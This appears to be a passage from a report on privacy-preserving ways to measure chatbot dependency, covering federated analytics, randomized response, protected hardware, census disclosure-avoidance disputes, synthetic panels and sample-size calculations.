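*Adherence to non-pharmaceutical interventions following COVID-19 vaccination* (Rader, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024) used secure aggregation to study mask-wearing, social distancing and movement. American adults took part for six months through an Android app, Google Health Studies. They answered weekly surveys, and their phones recorded how long they spent at home and at work. Google Health told participants that their individual answers and location history would stay on their devices. The researchers found, for example, that fully vaccinated people were less likely than partially vaccinated people to report always wearing a mask.

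The study shows that a federated cohort is feasible, but the researchers lost a lot of data. Of 9,318 people who consented, 5,952 contributed to the first queries and 3,808 to the last. Even in a period when more than 90 percent of participants were enrolled, the researchers obtained outcome data for only about 30 percent. Some people skipped surveys, and others erased their records by deleting the app before the researchers ran their queries. To contribute, a phone also had to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network at the same time as other phones. A study of dependency might therefore miss the people it most needs to include, since someone who talks to a chatbot in bed until 3 a.m. rarely leaves the phone idle.

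The researchers could not tell which weekly surveys came from the same person, so six reports of always wearing a mask might have come from six people or from one. They estimated the number of people by dividing the number of reports by the average number of responses per person. In principle, each phone could have compared its owner's first and last surveys and sent only the change. But the researchers would have had to plan that query, and they could not go back to individual records to adjust for something they had overlooked.

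Each comparison had a privacy budget of ln 3, or about 1.1. Participants could contribute to many comparisons, so the guarantee for a person's combined contributions was weaker. The researchers could not release even the aggregate data, because neither the consent form nor the privacy analysis covered its release. A federated study of dependency should cover release in both before it begins, or outsiders will be unable to check its results.

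### Randomized response

Local differential privacy protects people even if the server is dishonest, because each phone adds noise to its own result before sending it. The simplest method is randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s. For a yes-or-no question, the phone sends the true answer with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, p is about 73 percent.

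Suppose a classifier on the phones of 10,000 users flags 2 percent of them, or 200 people, for possible dependency. On average, 146 of the flagged users' phones send "yes", and so do 2,636 of the other 9,800. Someone whose phone sends "yes" therefore has only about a 5 percent chance of being flagged. If Y is the share of "yes" answers, researchers can estimate the true share as

(Y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

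which here gives (0.278 − 0.269) / 0.462, or 2 percent. The standard error of the estimate is

√(Y(1 − Y) / n) / (2p − 1)

or about 1 percentage point for n = 10,000. Without privacy noise, a random sample of 10,000 people would have a standard error of 0.14 points. To match that precision with randomized response, the researchers would need about 480,000 users. A trusted holder with the same privacy budget could publish the count with a typical error of 1.4 users, while here the noise alone contributes an error of about 96.

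The error is much larger with weekly reports. If each phone splits ε = 1 evenly across 52 reports, every weekly estimate has a standard error of about 52 percentage points. Even if all 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025 took part, the standard error would be about 0.18 percentage points, which is larger than the share of users OpenAI estimated to be strongly attached (0.15 percent).

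Each phone would do better to report in only one randomly chosen week and use its whole privacy budget then. *Improving the utility of locally differentially private protocols* (Arcolezi, Couchot and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for surveys with several questions. Asking each person one question at random gives more accurate results than splitting the budget among all the questions. With about 192 phones reporting each week, the weekly error would fall from 52 points to 7, but the panel would become a repeated cross-section.

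*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes how Apple uses local noise to find popular requests for Genmoji, its AI-generated emoji. Phones whose owners have opted in report whether they have encountered a particular phrase, but they sometimes send a random response instead. Apple sets the noise so that a phrase becomes visible only if hundreds of people use it, and collects no identifier that could link a response to an account. This method suits a search for common requests, but it would hide rare signs of dependency and could not connect one person's responses over time.

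### Saved answers and changing states

If a phone adds fresh noise to the same answer every week, an observer can average the noise away. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) gives an example in which each report is true with 75 percent probability. If 75 of someone's 100 reports are "yes", the chance that the true answer is "no" is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴.

RAPPOR, which Google used in its Chrome browser, prevents this with memoization. The device randomizes each answer once, saves the result and reuses it whenever the true answer is the same. It also adds fresh noise to every report, so nobody can use the saved answer as a tag to track the device. Google used the method to detect software that had hijacked people's browser settings. These settings suit the method because they seldom change, and the protection works best for values that stay the same.

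Dependency can develop and fade, so a phone would need one saved answer for flagged weeks and another for unflagged weeks. Suppose the classifier first flags a woman in July and flags her every week after that, and her phone created both saved answers at ε = 1. The two answers have a 61 percent chance of differing, and if they do, an observer with enough of her reports could see that something changed in July. If the answer switched from "no" to "yes", an observer who had thought she was as likely to be recovering from a dependency as developing one would now be 88 percent sure that she was developing one.

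Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017) acknowledge in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* that memoization violates differential privacy because it reveals whose values keep changing. They designed a version of memoization for Microsoft, which used it to measure time spent in apps on millions of Windows devices. Their method rounds each person's usage before randomizing it, so small daily differences usually leave the saved answer unchanged. Someone whose use stays near ten minutes a day is well protected, but a jump to three hours is harder to hide, so they propose another layer of noise for large changes.

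*Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (Joseph, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that keeps the formal guarantee by having phones report less often. Each phone checks whether its owner's data have changed since the last update and sends a noisy vote on whether the published figure needs replacing. The system makes a new estimate only when enough phones vote for one, so the privacy loss depends on how often the population's data change.

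The method's accuracy guarantee assumes that people belong to a few large groups whose members behave alike. With 10,000 users in two groups, weekly updates for a year, ε = 1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula requires about 2,500 people in the smaller group. A group of 200 dependent users would be far too small. The method also tracks only the overall share, so it cannot show whether the same people stay flagged.

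*Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (Arcolezi, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2022) introduces LOLOHA, a method that limits how many saved answers a phone needs. It randomly sorts the possible values into a few groups and saves one noisy answer per group. The number of nights in a month on which someone sought comfort has 32 possible values, from 0 to 31. RAPPOR could use up to 32 times the privacy budget of a single saved answer, while LOLOHA with two groups would use at most twice that budget. LOLOHA has no such advantage for a yes-or-no flag, which has only two possible values.

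LOLOHA's long-term guarantee also protects the values but not their order, so it may not hide when someone's behavior changed. Arcolezi and colleagues prove that some compromise is unavoidable, because if every report uses at least α of the privacy budget, no method can stay within a total of ε for more than about ε/α reports. With ε = 1 and α = 0.05, the limit is about 20 reports.

A study of dependency can avoid most of these problems by keeping the weekly flags on the phone. At the end of the year, each phone could send one randomized answer to a question such as whether its owner had at least five more flagged weeks in the second half than in the first. With 10,000 users and ε = 1, the error would again be about 1 percentage point, and nobody else would see when the owner's behavior changed.

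### Protected hardware

A phone may be too slow to run the language model needed to judge a long conversation. A server can instead run the model in protected hardware (a trusted execution environment), a sealed part of its processor and memory that even the server's owner should be unable to inspect.

In the system Cheu and colleagues built at Google, the phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Google publishes the code and a record of the permitted programs, so outsiders can check what the server is allowed to do. A language model inside the hardware assigns each upload to a category, and only totals with noise added leave the hardware.

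| | Secure aggregation | Randomized response | Protected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | A disguised result | A noisy result | Encrypted raw data |
| What receives the noise | The total | Each person's result | The total |
| Where software reads conversations | On the phone | On the phone | On the server |
| What users must trust besides their phone | That the operator follows the procedure and controls few of the phones | Nothing else | The hardware and its manufacturer |

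Google first used the system to find new words for its Android keyboard, Gboard, as described in Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. A related system now trains Gboard's language models, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026).

The closest use to chatbot research is in Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones that transcribes speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports that Google analyzes a subset of transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. A small model sorts the transcripts into topics, and Google publishes the distribution with ε = 1. Developers could also ask the model whether a user is frustrated. Asking whether someone seems dependent on a chatbot would technically work the same way, but Recorder's transcripts are mostly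 of things like meetings and reminders, and the published analysis does not follow anyone over time.

Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit, although Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as user-level. The guarantee for a person's whole week therefore depends on how often the phone uploads. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the server group uploads with an encrypted identifier, which phones could replace periodically. A year-long study would need an identifier that lasted all year, or a phone that stored a year of flags and uploaded one summary.

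Protected hardware can also fail. Tandon (2026), in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, acknowledges known attacks on current hardware, and Cheu and colleagues note that the timing of a program or the length of an encrypted file can leak information. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, therefore combine the hardware with a new form of secure aggregation in which each phone sends its data in a single message. If an attacker broke into the hardware, individual results would still be encrypted. Google plans to use this method to evaluate Android's on-device safety features. However, a server that never decrypts an individual's data cannot run a language model on it, so in research on conversations the phone would have to do the classification.

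### Where these methods would help with chatbots

For most chatbots, federated methods would protect data that the company already has. ChatGPT, for example, cannot reply to a message unless OpenAI's servers process it. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) points out that federated training of mental health tools keeps patients' data local, but patients usually still send their messages to a server when they use the trained model. OpenAI could analyze stored conversations inside protected hardware to keep its analysts from seeing anyone's history, but a hacker or a court could still obtain the originals.

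These methods are more useful when the company has no readable copy of users' conversations. A companion chatbot that runs entirely on a phone leaves no conversations on a server, so researchers would have to run at least part of their analysis on the phone to study those conversations. The company may also lack a readable copy when a chatbot runs in protected hardware. Cheu and colleagues note that companies already run language models on sensitive data in such hardware, although outsiders can verify some of these systems better than others.

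Phones could also record that a temporary or deleted chat took place by saving a single flag for the night and none of the text. This would need separate permission, because many people delete conversations to leave no trace of them. A controlling partner who knows the passcode could also find the flag.

Phones can measure parts of life that chatbot logs omit, such as sleep and time away from home, and so help researchers find out whether chatbot use is displacing them. McDuff, Barakat and colleagues (2024), in *The Google Health Digital Well-Being Study*, planned four weeks of phone records and mood surveys, with sleep data from people who wore a Fitbit. They used the same app as the pandemic study but, with participants' consent, sent individual records to a central database. To limit what the records revealed, they stored hours of use by type of app and replaced exact locations with labels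 such as "home" and "work".

The study eventually covered more than 10,000 adults and 250,000 days of phone use. According to the University of Oregon's *Study finds minimal link between smartphone use and adult well-being*, links between phone use and mood were weak or statistically insignificant. Central records let researchers examine patterns within individuals, which is much harder with totals alone. But the study did not separate chatbots from other apps.

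Other federated work on mental health trains models rather than measuring users. *FedMentor* (2025) adapts language models to sensitive mental health text. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026) trains a support chatbot with noise added to each participant's update, but its ten "participants" were topic categories in a dataset.

### People who use several chatbots

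A phone is also a good place to combine data on a person's use of different companies' chatbots. Suppose a man confides in ChatGPT on 25 nights in March, then switches to Replika and does the same in April. His phone could count 25 nights in each month without him having to donate his conversations to researchers.

Companies could instead use secure aggregation to add up their totals, but they would count some people twice. If two companies each flag 20,000 users, the number of different people could be from 20,000 to 40,000. To find the overlap, the companies would have to match accounts, perhaps by email address, which could create a new and sensitive link between a person's work assistant and their AI partner.

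Counting chatbot use on the phone avoids that link but leaves gaps. An operating system can record how long an app is open, but not whether someone spent two hours seeking comfort or getting help with a tax return. To make that distinction, each chatbot app would have to pass the phone a simple nightly flag, and the companies would have to agree on what it means. The phone would also miss conversations on a laptop, so someone who switched devices could appear to have quit. Apple and Google control the software that could do the counting, and both sell AI products, so an independent group should write the questions and publish the totals.

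## Census and household-panel disputes over privacy protection

Government statisticians have faced the trade-off between privacy and detail for much longer than chatbot companies. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the results of the 2020 census, after concluding from an experiment on its own published tables that older methods had failed. Critics disputed the experiment and complained about errors in the figures for small places. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned the method.

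The Bureau also runs the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), the panel on which Bun and colleagues tested their synthetic histories. SIPP resembles a study of dependency more closely than the census does, because the Bureau interviews the same people repeatedly for it.

### Rebuilding records from published tables

A reconstruction attack infers individual records from published tables. Suppose a census block has three residents. One table shows a man aged 34 and two women aged 34 and 71, and another shows that the only Asian resident is male. Together, the tables reveal that a 34-year-old Asian man lives there. For larger blocks, a computer can treat each published number as an equation and search for a set of records that satisfies all of them.

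Census Bureau staff used public tables from the 2010 census to rebuild a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308.7 million people counted. About 46 percent of the rebuilt records matched a real one exactly, and 71 percent matched if age could be off by a year. To attach names, the staff searched commercial databases for people of the same sex and age on the same block, and found a candidate for 138 million records. They checked these against the confidential census answers and confirmed 52 million, or 17 percent of the population.

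Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) traces the figure of 52 million to a court declaration by John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist. Abowd also estimated that an attacker with much better outside data could correctly identify up to 179 million people.

The Bureau had already given the 2010 tables some protection by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. An aggregation threshold would not reliably stop this kind of attack either. If a chatbot company published flagged users by age and country, by country and subscription, and by subscription and age, each table could meet the threshold, but combining the three could still expose someone.

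### How the Bureau added noise

For 2020, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system called the TopDown Algorithm:

1. The system counts people by characteristics such as race, ethnicity and voting age, for the whole country and for every state, county, neighborhood and block.
2. It adds random noise to the counts.
3. Starting with the country and working down, it looks for whole numbers that are close to the noisy counts, are never negative, and add up correctly, so that the counties in a state sum to the state.
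4. It creates artificial records that fit those numbers and produces the published tables from them.

The Bureau added no noise to state population totals, which determine how many seats each state gets in Congress.

Making the results consistent creates further errors. Suppose 100 blocks have no Asian residents. Noise makes some of those counts positive and others negative. Once the system raises the negative counts to zero, only the positive errors remain, and it has to lower other counts to keep the county total right. The counts therefore tend to be too high for small groups and too low for large ones. The system also produced some implausible blocks, such as ones with children but no adults.

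The Bureau set ε at 17.14 for people's records in the data that states use to draw voting districts. At that level, one person's answers could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 28 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak. As with URANIA at ε = 25, the noise may still protect people far better than the guarantee requires. The Bureau had used 10.3 in test data released in April 2021, and raised ε after data users asked for more accuracy.

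### Whether the experiment identified anyone

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected that the Bureau's experiment had no control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they simulated an attacker who guesses at random. A random combination of age and sex matched at least one resident of the block 52.6 percent of the time. When they also assigned each guess the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41 percent of the guesses matched a real person on all four characteristics, close to the Bureau's 46 percent.

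In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), Paul Francis used the protected 2020 data to guess that each person belonged to the majority race and ethnicity of their block. This inferred race and ethnicity at least as well as the Bureau's attack had. Francis did not conclude that the 2020 protections had failed. Census tables are supposed to show what neighborhoods are like, so a privacy test that counts such guesses as breaches is too strict.

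The Bureau's best reply concerns people outside their block's racial or ethnic majority, since guessing the majority is always wrong for them. In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues reported that an attacker using only published data could perfectly reconstruct every record in 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people, and verify that the records were correct. Within those blocks, they inferred race and ethnicity with 95 percent accuracy for 3.4 million people who were outside the majority and whose combination of age and sex was unique on their block.

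The critics were right that the original match rates exaggerated what an attacker would gain. The later experiment is much better evidence of a real weakness, although outsiders cannot check it against the confidential records. The two sides also disagree about how much harm such a disclosure would do, since neighbors usually already know each other's race and approximate age.

Dependency resembles the cases in the later experiment. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users were strongly attached to ChatGPT, so guessing that any given user is not would be right 99.85 percent of the time and would expose nobody. A fair test of a chatbot company's tables would measure how often an attacker can correctly identify the 0.15 percent who are. Dependency, unlike age or race, may also be unknown even to a person's family.

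### Errors in small places

An error of five people is trivial in a city of 100,000 but is 5 percent of a village of 100. In *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and its Impact on Redistricting* (2021), Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues found that the Census Bureau's test data systematically undercounted racially or politically mixed precincts. They warned that states might be unable to draw the equal-population districts that courts require.

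The Bureau raised the privacy budget after releasing those test data. It also advised people to combine blocks into larger areas, where many of the errors cancel out. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (2024), by most of the same researchers, found that before the system made the counts consistent, they were too noisy to be useful, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. After that step, they were about as accurate as swapping would have made them. The remaining errors were generally no larger than other errors in the census, but could still be substantial in places with few people.

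This is a fairly favorable verdict from researchers who had been prominent critics. It also suggests that some people who complained were comparing the noisy data with an accurate published version that never existed, because swapping had distorted small-area figures for decades and nobody outside the Bureau could measure by how much.

### The 2026 ban on noise

Alabama sued over differential privacy in March 2021, failed to win an injunction, and dropped the case later that year. In 2025, Republican groups in Florida challenged the 2020 census over both differential privacy and imputation, in which the Census Bureau estimates how many people live at addresses it could not reach. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, three federal judges dismissed the case in February 2026 because the groups had sued too late.

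The groups filed a new complaint, and in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida treats it as an attack on imputation. The judges dismissed the complaint in July, and the groups appealed to the Supreme Court. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the Court to consider only whether the groups have the right to sue and whether they sued in time. The appeal is therefore unlikely to settle whether the Bureau may add noise.

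By then the government had ended the practice. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order dated June 4, prohibits noise in any statistical product of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must prefer coarsening, or publishing less detail through rounding, grouping or ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical judgment.

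The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban responds to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau interprets the ban as covering record swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy. Data already published can stay unchanged, and outside researchers working in secure federal data centers may still use other methods. The Bureau plans to release test data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

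The one advantage of coarsening is that readers can see it. A range is obviously imprecise, while a noisy count of 37 looks exact. But coarsening can destroy more information than noise does. In the panel of 10,000 chatbot users described earlier, about 15 are strongly attached. Noise at ε = 1 would typically change that count by one or two people, while rounding to the nearest 50 would turn it into zero.

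Coarse tables can also remain vulnerable to reconstruction. Johnson and Bowen point out in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has previously called insufficient. Abowd and colleagues had also tested suppression and found that withholding enough figures for even partial protection would ruin the data for redistricting.

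The ban soon disrupted the American Community Survey, the country's largest household survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order for the indefinite delay the Bureau announced in August. IPUMS, the Minnesota data organization that Ruggles founded, signed the coalition's letter, so opposing the Bureau's 2020 methods doesn't imply supporting the ban's effects. The Bureau released the delayed one-year estimates on October 29, the first under the new policy, according to the Census State Data Centers (2026). The Census Bureau (2026) now aims to publish the five-year estimates in January 2027.

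It is unclear how much data the public will lose. Census Bureau leaders took questions at a statistics conference in August. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reported, from attendees' notes, that the Bureau would stop publishing entire data sets. Hart's account of the same session, in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), reported that the Bureau was not discontinuing any data products. Both reports could be partly right if the Bureau keeps a product but publishes far fewer tables for it.

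### Why household histories identify people

SIPP interviews people once a year for up to four years and asks about each month in between. A single month of answers may fit thousands of people, but a sequence of ordinary events can fit only one. Suppose that in a county of 500,000 adults, 1 percent move house in any given month, 2 percent start a new job and 0.3 percent have a child. If these events were independent, the expected number of people who moved in March, changed jobs in June and had a child in October would be

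500,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.003 = 0.3

A person with that history is therefore probably the only one in the county. A former colleague might know all three facts and could use them to find the person's record and see their income and benefits.

In *The Re-identification Risk of Canadians from Longitudinal Demographics* (2011), Khaled El Emam and colleagues found that almost 98 percent of people in Montreal were unique by postal code, date of birth and gender. Even more people were unique when the data covered several years, so the researchers had to use much less precise details to make people hard to single out.

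Even yes-or-no flags can identify someone when they are recorded every month. If a classifier flagged a random 2 percent of a million chatbot users each month, the expected number flagged in March, June, July and November, and in no other month that year, would be about 0.14. Real flags would tend to persist, so some patterns would be much more common, but irregular ones would still be rare. A husband who remembers his wife's four worst months could recognize her from a file of monthly flags alone.

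The National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) examined how the Bureau could protect the privacy of SIPP respondents without making the data useless. One of its answers is tiered access, which gives people more detailed data under stricter controls. Members of the public might get a simplified or synthetic file, while approved researchers could analyze more detailed records through a secure online system or a federal research data center.

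For the public file, the roadmap describes three kinds of synthetic data. Full synthesis replaces every value, which is very difficult for a large survey that follows people over time. Partial synthesis replaces only certain variables, such as sensitive or identifying ones. Selective synthesis changes records only for the people an intruder could most easily recognize. It preserves more of the real data but gives a weaker guarantee of privacy.

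Selective synthesis, which replaces the most recognizable records with artificial ones, would work poorly for studying dependency. In a chatbot panel, those records would often belong to people with unusual histories, such as someone who quit and relapsed three times. Replacing them would remove much of what the researchers wanted to study.

Synthetic records are not automatically safe either. A model that fits the original data too closely can produce a record that nearly copies a real person's. Attackers may also be able to work out whether someone was in the original data, which would be revealing if everyone in the panel had sought help for chatbot dependency. The roadmap therefore discusses building differential privacy into the process, as Bun and colleagues did.

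### Which results survived in synthetic data

The Bureau has published a synthetic version of SIPP, called the SIPP Synthetic Beta, for more than a decade. The confidential original links survey answers from about 783,000 people to tax and Social Security records. To create the synthetic version, the Bureau modeled one variable after another and drew artificial values from each model.

Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, ran the same earnings analyses on both versions. Both researchers work at the Bureau, which gave them access to records that few outsiders can see.

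| Comparison with the confidential data | Result |
|---|---|
| Median error in descriptive statistics | 8% |
| Median error in regression results | 24% |
| Regression results with the same sign | 79% |
| Regression results with the same statistical conclusion | 63% |
| Regression results with overlapping confidence intervals | 52% |

The process preserved medians better than averages or measures of spread, which depend more on the extreme values it tends to alter. Results were poor when researchers added outside data, because the models did not capture how those data related to the survey.

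Analyses that track the same people over time, which a study of dependency needs most, also gave poor results. Stanley and Totty think this is probably because the Bureau modeled people's earnings each year rather than the changes in their earnings. A small error in yearly earnings can be large compared with the change from one year to the next. Suppose synthetic dependency scores on a five-point scale have independent random errors of 0.3 points. An average score of 3 would still be about 3, but one person's change between two surveys would be off by about 0.4 points, enough to hide a gradual increase.

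When the synthetic and real data led to different conclusions, the synthetic data had almost always lost a statistically significant relationship. A synthetic chatbot panel that showed no link between heavy use and later isolation would therefore be weak evidence that no link existed.

Stanley and Totty expect newer methods to do better because the Bureau first developed this one in 2003. That is plausible, but their comparison covers one data set and mostly concerns earnings, so it can't be used to predict how accurate synthetic histories of chatbot use would be. The Bureau also apparently could not publish an improved version under its reading of the 2026 order.

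### Checking a result against the real data

Researchers can develop an analysis on synthetic data and then send their code to a validation service, where the data holder's staff run it on the confidential data and release the result after a privacy review. The Census Bureau has done this for users of the SIPP Synthetic Beta. Validation gives researchers a usable answer, but it takes staff time, and each answer reveals a little more about the people in the data.

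A verification service reveals less because it reports only how well a result from the synthetic data agrees with the result from the real data. Its answers can still leak information if someone asks carefully targeted questions, so *Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates* (Lin and Reiter, 2024) presents a version that adds noise to them.

Suppose a synthetic panel suggests that 6 percent of users became more dependent during the year, and a researcher would accept any true figure from 4 to 8 percent. The service would work as follows:

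1. It randomly divides the 10,000 real participants into 25 groups of 400.
2. It calculates the share who became more dependent in each group.
3. It counts the groups whose share falls between 4 and 8 percent. Call this number S.
4. It adds Laplace noise to S and reports the result.

Each participant belongs to one group, so one person's record can change S by at most 1. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 groups. About 23 of the 25 groups should fall within the range if the true share is 6 percent, but only about 4 should if it is 3 percent, so the noise would rarely be large enough to make one case look like the other.

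A verification service would show the researcher only that 6 percent was probably wrong, not that the true figure was 3 percent. Each check also uses up some of the privacy budget. Lin and Reiter note that the privacy guarantee covers only the additional disclosure from the check, and that most synthetic data so far have no such guarantee. A chatbot company should therefore protect the synthetic panel and the checks under one budget, and researchers should save their checks for results they intend to publish.

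### What chatbot researchers can borrow

The census dispute shows that small groups lose the most from privacy protection. An unnamed Bureau official said so at the August conference, according to Talking Points Memo, and said these groups are also the hardest to protect. In chatbot research, they could include dependent users who are over 80 or who speak a less common language. A company should test its method on such groups before publishing, since an average error across all users would hide larger errors for them.

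Outside researchers should help decide how to allocate the privacy budget. The Census Bureau released test versions of its 2010 data, and people who draw districts or study small towns could show which errors mattered to them. A chatbot company could do the same with artificial user histories. Researchers might then give up breakdowns by age in exchange for an accurate count of people who tried to quit and failed. Chatbot users should also have a say, because a larger budget gives researchers more accurate data but users less privacy.

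Tiered access could work much as it does for SIPP:

| Level | Who has access | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | A few planned yearly counts, with noise |
| Synthetic | Registered researchers | Artificial monthly histories and a limited number of checks |
| Secure | Approved researchers | Real monthly flags and survey answers, in a controlled system |

Most researchers would never need the secure level, but it would let someone outside the company check whether the other two levels were misleading. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers had no such level.

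Other parts of the census model do not apply to a chatbot panel. US residents are legally required to answer the census, so the Bureau reaches nearly everyone, and noise can be an important part of the remaining error. A chatbot panel would depend on volunteers, and the people who refuse or leave could distort its results far more than noise does. But volunteers can agree to weaker protection in exchange for more useful research, which census respondents can't do. SIPP, which is also voluntary, is a closer model in this respect.

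The Bureau also has a public mandate to collect data for statistics, and the law forbids it from using people's answers for other purposes. Chatbot companies collect conversations to run a product. If a company added noise to its data as the Bureau does, but without comparable limits on how it used that data itself, it would leave out the more important protection.

Census and SIPP answers mostly fit into fixed categories, such as age or monthly income. A classifier first has to sort chatbot conversations into categories, and its mistakes enter the data before noise or synthesis adds further error. A verification service could confirm that a synthetic panel matches the classifier's labels for real conversations, but it could not confirm that those labels are correct.

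A statistical agency is supposed to be independent of people who might prefer different numbers, but the events of 2026 suggest that this independence is fragile. Bureau officials deny that the ban had political aims, but the order came from the department above them. Schneider (2026), in *Trump appointees push out longtime Census Bureau leader*, reports that the acting director still holds a post in that department and that the head of the American Community Survey office was forced out in November. A research team inside a chatbot company has even less independence, since its employer sells the product the team is studying. A contract with an outside research group could fix the questions, the privacy budget and the publication date before anyone sees the results, so that executives could not change the method because they disliked the results.

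## How many users and months each method needs

Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's users are emotionally dependent one January and 3 percent the next. On a platform with a million users, that is 10,000 more people. This section uses the same example to test every method. Both rates, and the sample sizes and error rates calculated from them below, are illustrations, not estimates.

### Detecting the rise

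Researchers usually aim for 80 percent statistical power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise that really happened. They also usually test at the 5 percent level, which means accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing changed. Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen (2023), in *A framework for sample size calculations in longitudinal surveys*, give a formula for the number of people each survey needs. For two surveys of equal size, it is

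n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2γ(p₁₂ − p₁p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who are dependent in each survey, p₁₂ is the share who are dependent in both, and γ is the fraction of participants who answer both. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

Repeated cross-sections use new people each time, so γ is 0 and each survey needs about 3,800 people. In a panel, γ is 1. If people's answers in the two years correlate at 0.5, then p₁₂ is about 1.25 percent and the panel needs about 1,950 people. A panel that replaces half its members between surveys needs about 2,900 people.

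The number of users a panel needs depends on how long dependency lasts. If no dependent users recovered during the year, about 780 users would be enough. If all of them recovered and other users became dependent in their place, the panel would need about 3,900, slightly more than a repeated cross-section.

A large platform can easily reach these numbers without keeping histories. With a fresh random sample of 100,000 users each January, the standard error of the change would be about 0.07 percentage points, one-fourteenth of the rise from 2 to 3 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable system at Pinterest that measures how often people see posts that break the platform's rules. With 50,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a relative change of about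 6 percent from one week to the next, far smaller than the 50 percent relative change in a rise from 2 to 3 percent.

Privacy noise would not be a problem either, since even with user-level protection, each of 52 weekly counts would be off by only about 74 people in a million. Randomized response at ε = 1 would need about 150,000 users per survey, which is still feasible for a large company.

### Three ways to reach 3 percent

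The same rise can happen in very different ways. Each row of this table starts with a million users, 20,000 of them dependent.

| What happens during the year | Users at the end | Dependent users at the end | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 existing users become dependent | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 3% |
| 250,000 people join, 7 percent of them already dependent on another chatbot | 1,250,000 | 37,500 | 3% |
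| 333,000 users who are not dependent leave | 667,000 | 20,000 | 3% |

Only the first row includes people who became dependent while using this chatbot. To tell the rows apart, the company would need to save one flag per account and count how many people changed status, joined or left.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared daily samples of about 1,000 conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot with the histories of 11,905 people over six months of 2024. Across the platform, the number of messages per conversation rose by about half, mostly because newcomers used Copilot differently from the start. Individual users changed much less, and the conversations of moderately active users became shorter.

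The researchers did not measure dependency, and they note that their averages could hide individuals who changed in opposite directions. Their study does show that researchers can follow accounts while giving users some protection. Software removed personal details from the conversations, and every published figure covered more than 200 people.

Individual habits can also change. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studied conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Expressive conversations, in which users seek neither information nor help with a task, grew to roughly a fifth of the total in each country, and their share grew within individual users' histories. Expressing oneself is very different from dependency, but the contrast with Copilot means a company cannot assume either explanation for a rising total.

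A steady total can be just as misleading. Elkasabi and colleagues cite the US poverty rate in the 1970s, which stayed nearly the same even though the families in poverty changed.

### False flags

The calculations so far assume that researchers know exactly who is dependent, but a classifier will miss some dependent people and flag some who are not. Its sensitivity is the share of dependent people it flags, and its specificity is the share of other people it does not flag. The table shows the results a classifier with 80 percent sensitivity would give for 100,000 users.

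| True share and specificity | Dependent users flagged | Other users flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% dependent, 99% specificity | 1,600 | 980 | 2,580 |
| 3% dependent, 99% specificity | 2,400 | 970 | 3,370 |
| 2% dependent, 98% specificity | 1,600 | 1,960 | 3,560 |

In the first row, 38 percent of the flags are false. The last row shows what could happen if a model update lowered specificity by one percentage point. The classifier would flag 980 more people, although nobody had become more dependent. The real increase the study is looking for, 1,000 more dependent users, would add only 790 flags.

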